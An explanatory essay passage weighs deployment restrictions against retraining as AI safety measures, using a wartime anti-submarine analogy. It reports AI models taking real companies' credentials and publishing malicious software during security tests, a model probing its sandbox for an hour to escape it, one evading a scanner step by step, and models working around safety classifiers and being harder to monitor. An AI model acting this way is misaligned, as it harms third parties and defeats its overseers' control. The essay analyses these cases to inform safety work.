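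In four runs, a model took passwords and other credentials from a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed the open connection until the July review. Anthropic stopped all its security tests the day the review began, which shows that a developer can apply an access rule quickly once it knows of a problem.

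Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and of its operations than a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' conduct fits what their developers intend. A closed network would have prevented all three incidents, whatever the models were inclined to do. Anthropic also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in bounds.

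But the three models responded differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, compromised a company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. The three faced different scenarios, so this is weak evidence that newer training helped. Anthropic plans more training on Mythos 5's behaviour and tighter controls on the company's tests.

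### A model that outgrew its restrictions

OpenAI's restrictions on another model worked as designed but were no longer strong enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During an internal test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the task's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public website for code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, then found one and posted the results on GitHub.

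Earlier models had given up at the same point, so tests on them would have made the sandbox look adequate. In another case, the model got past a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable on their own. OpenAI's controls checked actions one at a time.

OpenAI had given the model only to a limited group of staff and was monitoring its use, so it found these failures before a wider release. Blackett had similarly regarded a weapon's first months in service as an extension of its trials. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. It also retrained the model. Its models had been getting worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer.

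OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but gives no catch rate or count of false alarms. The model had already misbehaved in all the replayed cases, so the test provides little evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious breach over the next several weeks.

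In August OpenAI went further and paused some of its training. Astra was showing potentially critical hacking ability, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if abilities outpaced safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI says in its account of preparing Astra that it paused certain training for two weeks, used the time to strengthen its monitoring, its alignment training and the isolation of its training systems, and held back some larger runs until late August. Retraining also depends on configuration, because a model in training can act on the systems around it.

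### What retraining achieved

The best recent evidence for retraining comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known problems, including deception, flattering agreement with users and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and keeping what worked. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, or at most about $960 per problem, plus the cost of training.

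For each problem, the agents could see their scores on several tests but not the questions, and a further test was hidden from them. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten problems, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents tried to improve their score on only one test, the gains did not generalise.

In two tests of flattering agreement, each run once, the best methods closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but the methods they kept could have damaged skills they did not test.

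In a later trial of the approach on a much stronger model, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Opus 4.8. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65 per cent on an audit of the ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The early version had already received some of that training, and the agent had been working to raise the same audit score, so 65 per cent probably somewhat overstates how well the method works.

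A test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack also shows a large change between models. It gives a model a very hard or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra did so in none of its runs. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout its training, from the choice of data to the grading of its work, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered. Astra's true rate could also be above zero. If the test had 300 runs, a true rate of 1 per cent would still produce no failures about one time in twenty.

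New weights can also weaken a safeguard that relies on the old ones. Developers monitor many models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the main tension over Astra is that it behaves better in tests but its reasoning may be harder to monitor. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at controlling what appears in their reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

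### The case for each

One argument for configuration is that the developer does not need to know what will go wrong. For example, a machine with no internet connection cannot attack a company over the internet, whatever goes wrong with the model. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, needed a test for every problem they trained against, and they name new and rare failures as a limit of their method. The effect of a setting is also easier to measure, because a developer can run the same weights with and without it, as Anthropic did with its system prompt. If the setting turns out badly, the developer can remove it the same day.

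The argument for retraining is that deployment settings have to be right everywhere, all the time. Both the OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked real systems while the usual safeguards were off, which the companies had sensibly done to measure what the models could do. The effects of training would have remained. Training also matters more as models become more persistent, because a model that will spend an hour looking for a gap is more likely to find one. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. These were fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, but that could still be up to 100 in every million.

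Much of the disagreement is about which harms remain. A few days of retraining could remove many of them with little inconvenience to users if most come from common failures that people already know how to test for, but restrictions on what the model can reach are more useful if most come from failures that nobody has foreseen. Anyone who expects models to improve at finding gaps faster than developers improve at closing them will want both retraining and restrictions, and may doubt that the two together are enough.

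### Where the wartime comparison holds

The resemblance is strongest for settings that nobody had checked, such as the 100-foot depth-charge setting and the ARC-AGI-3 harness, whose designers wanted a simple test that treated all models alike. Both original choices were sensible given their aims, and the lost performance became visible only when someone compared the results with what the equipment should have achieved.

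Opponents adapt in both anti-submarine warfare and AI safety. The Germans fitted U-boats with search receivers that could detect metre-wave radar, and people who attack AI models have developed new jailbreaks as defences have improved. A classifier's success rate against last year's attacks may therefore be a poor guide to its success against next year's, just as the radar's earlier sweep width was a poor guide to its performance once U-boats could detect it. Developers can update a classifier much faster than the Allies could replace a radar, but attackers can also share a new method within a day.

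The argument that better use of existing systems saves time and resources is weaker in AI than it was in the war. Blackett was comparing a change of setting with new equipment that took factories and years to produce. Chen and colleagues improved small models with half an hour of training, although a company still has to test a retrained frontier model before releasing it.

### Where it breaks

Rare harms are much harder to study than sinkings were. Wartime analysts wanted to raise the average success rate, so a tactic that failed nine times in ten could still be a great success. An AI developer may have to prevent a very damaging event that happens once in 100,000 sessions. A test of 10,000 sessions would miss such an event about 90 per cent of the time. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 sessions without a failure. Anthropic found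 six bad runs in 141,006, and only after it knew what to look for.

Developers can partly get around this problem by counting small breaches, such as a model using a permission it did not need, much as the analysts measured aiming errors instead of counting sinkings. This works only if whatever causes the small breaches also causes the serious ones, which is less certain than the link between a bomb's distance from the hull and its chance of sinking the boat.

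The other difference is that a depth charge had no tendencies of its own and could not try to bypass its fuse. Apart from wear and errors, it behaved the same on a test range as over a U-boat, whereas a model's behaviour depends on what it takes its situation to be. Mythos 5 published its package because it mistook the real internet for a simulation, and a model could also behave well because it mistakes a real task for a test. Analysts could study crews, bombs and U-boats separately, but an AI agent can be both the equipment under study and the thing trying to get past the restrictions, so improving the equipment may make the restrictions less effective.
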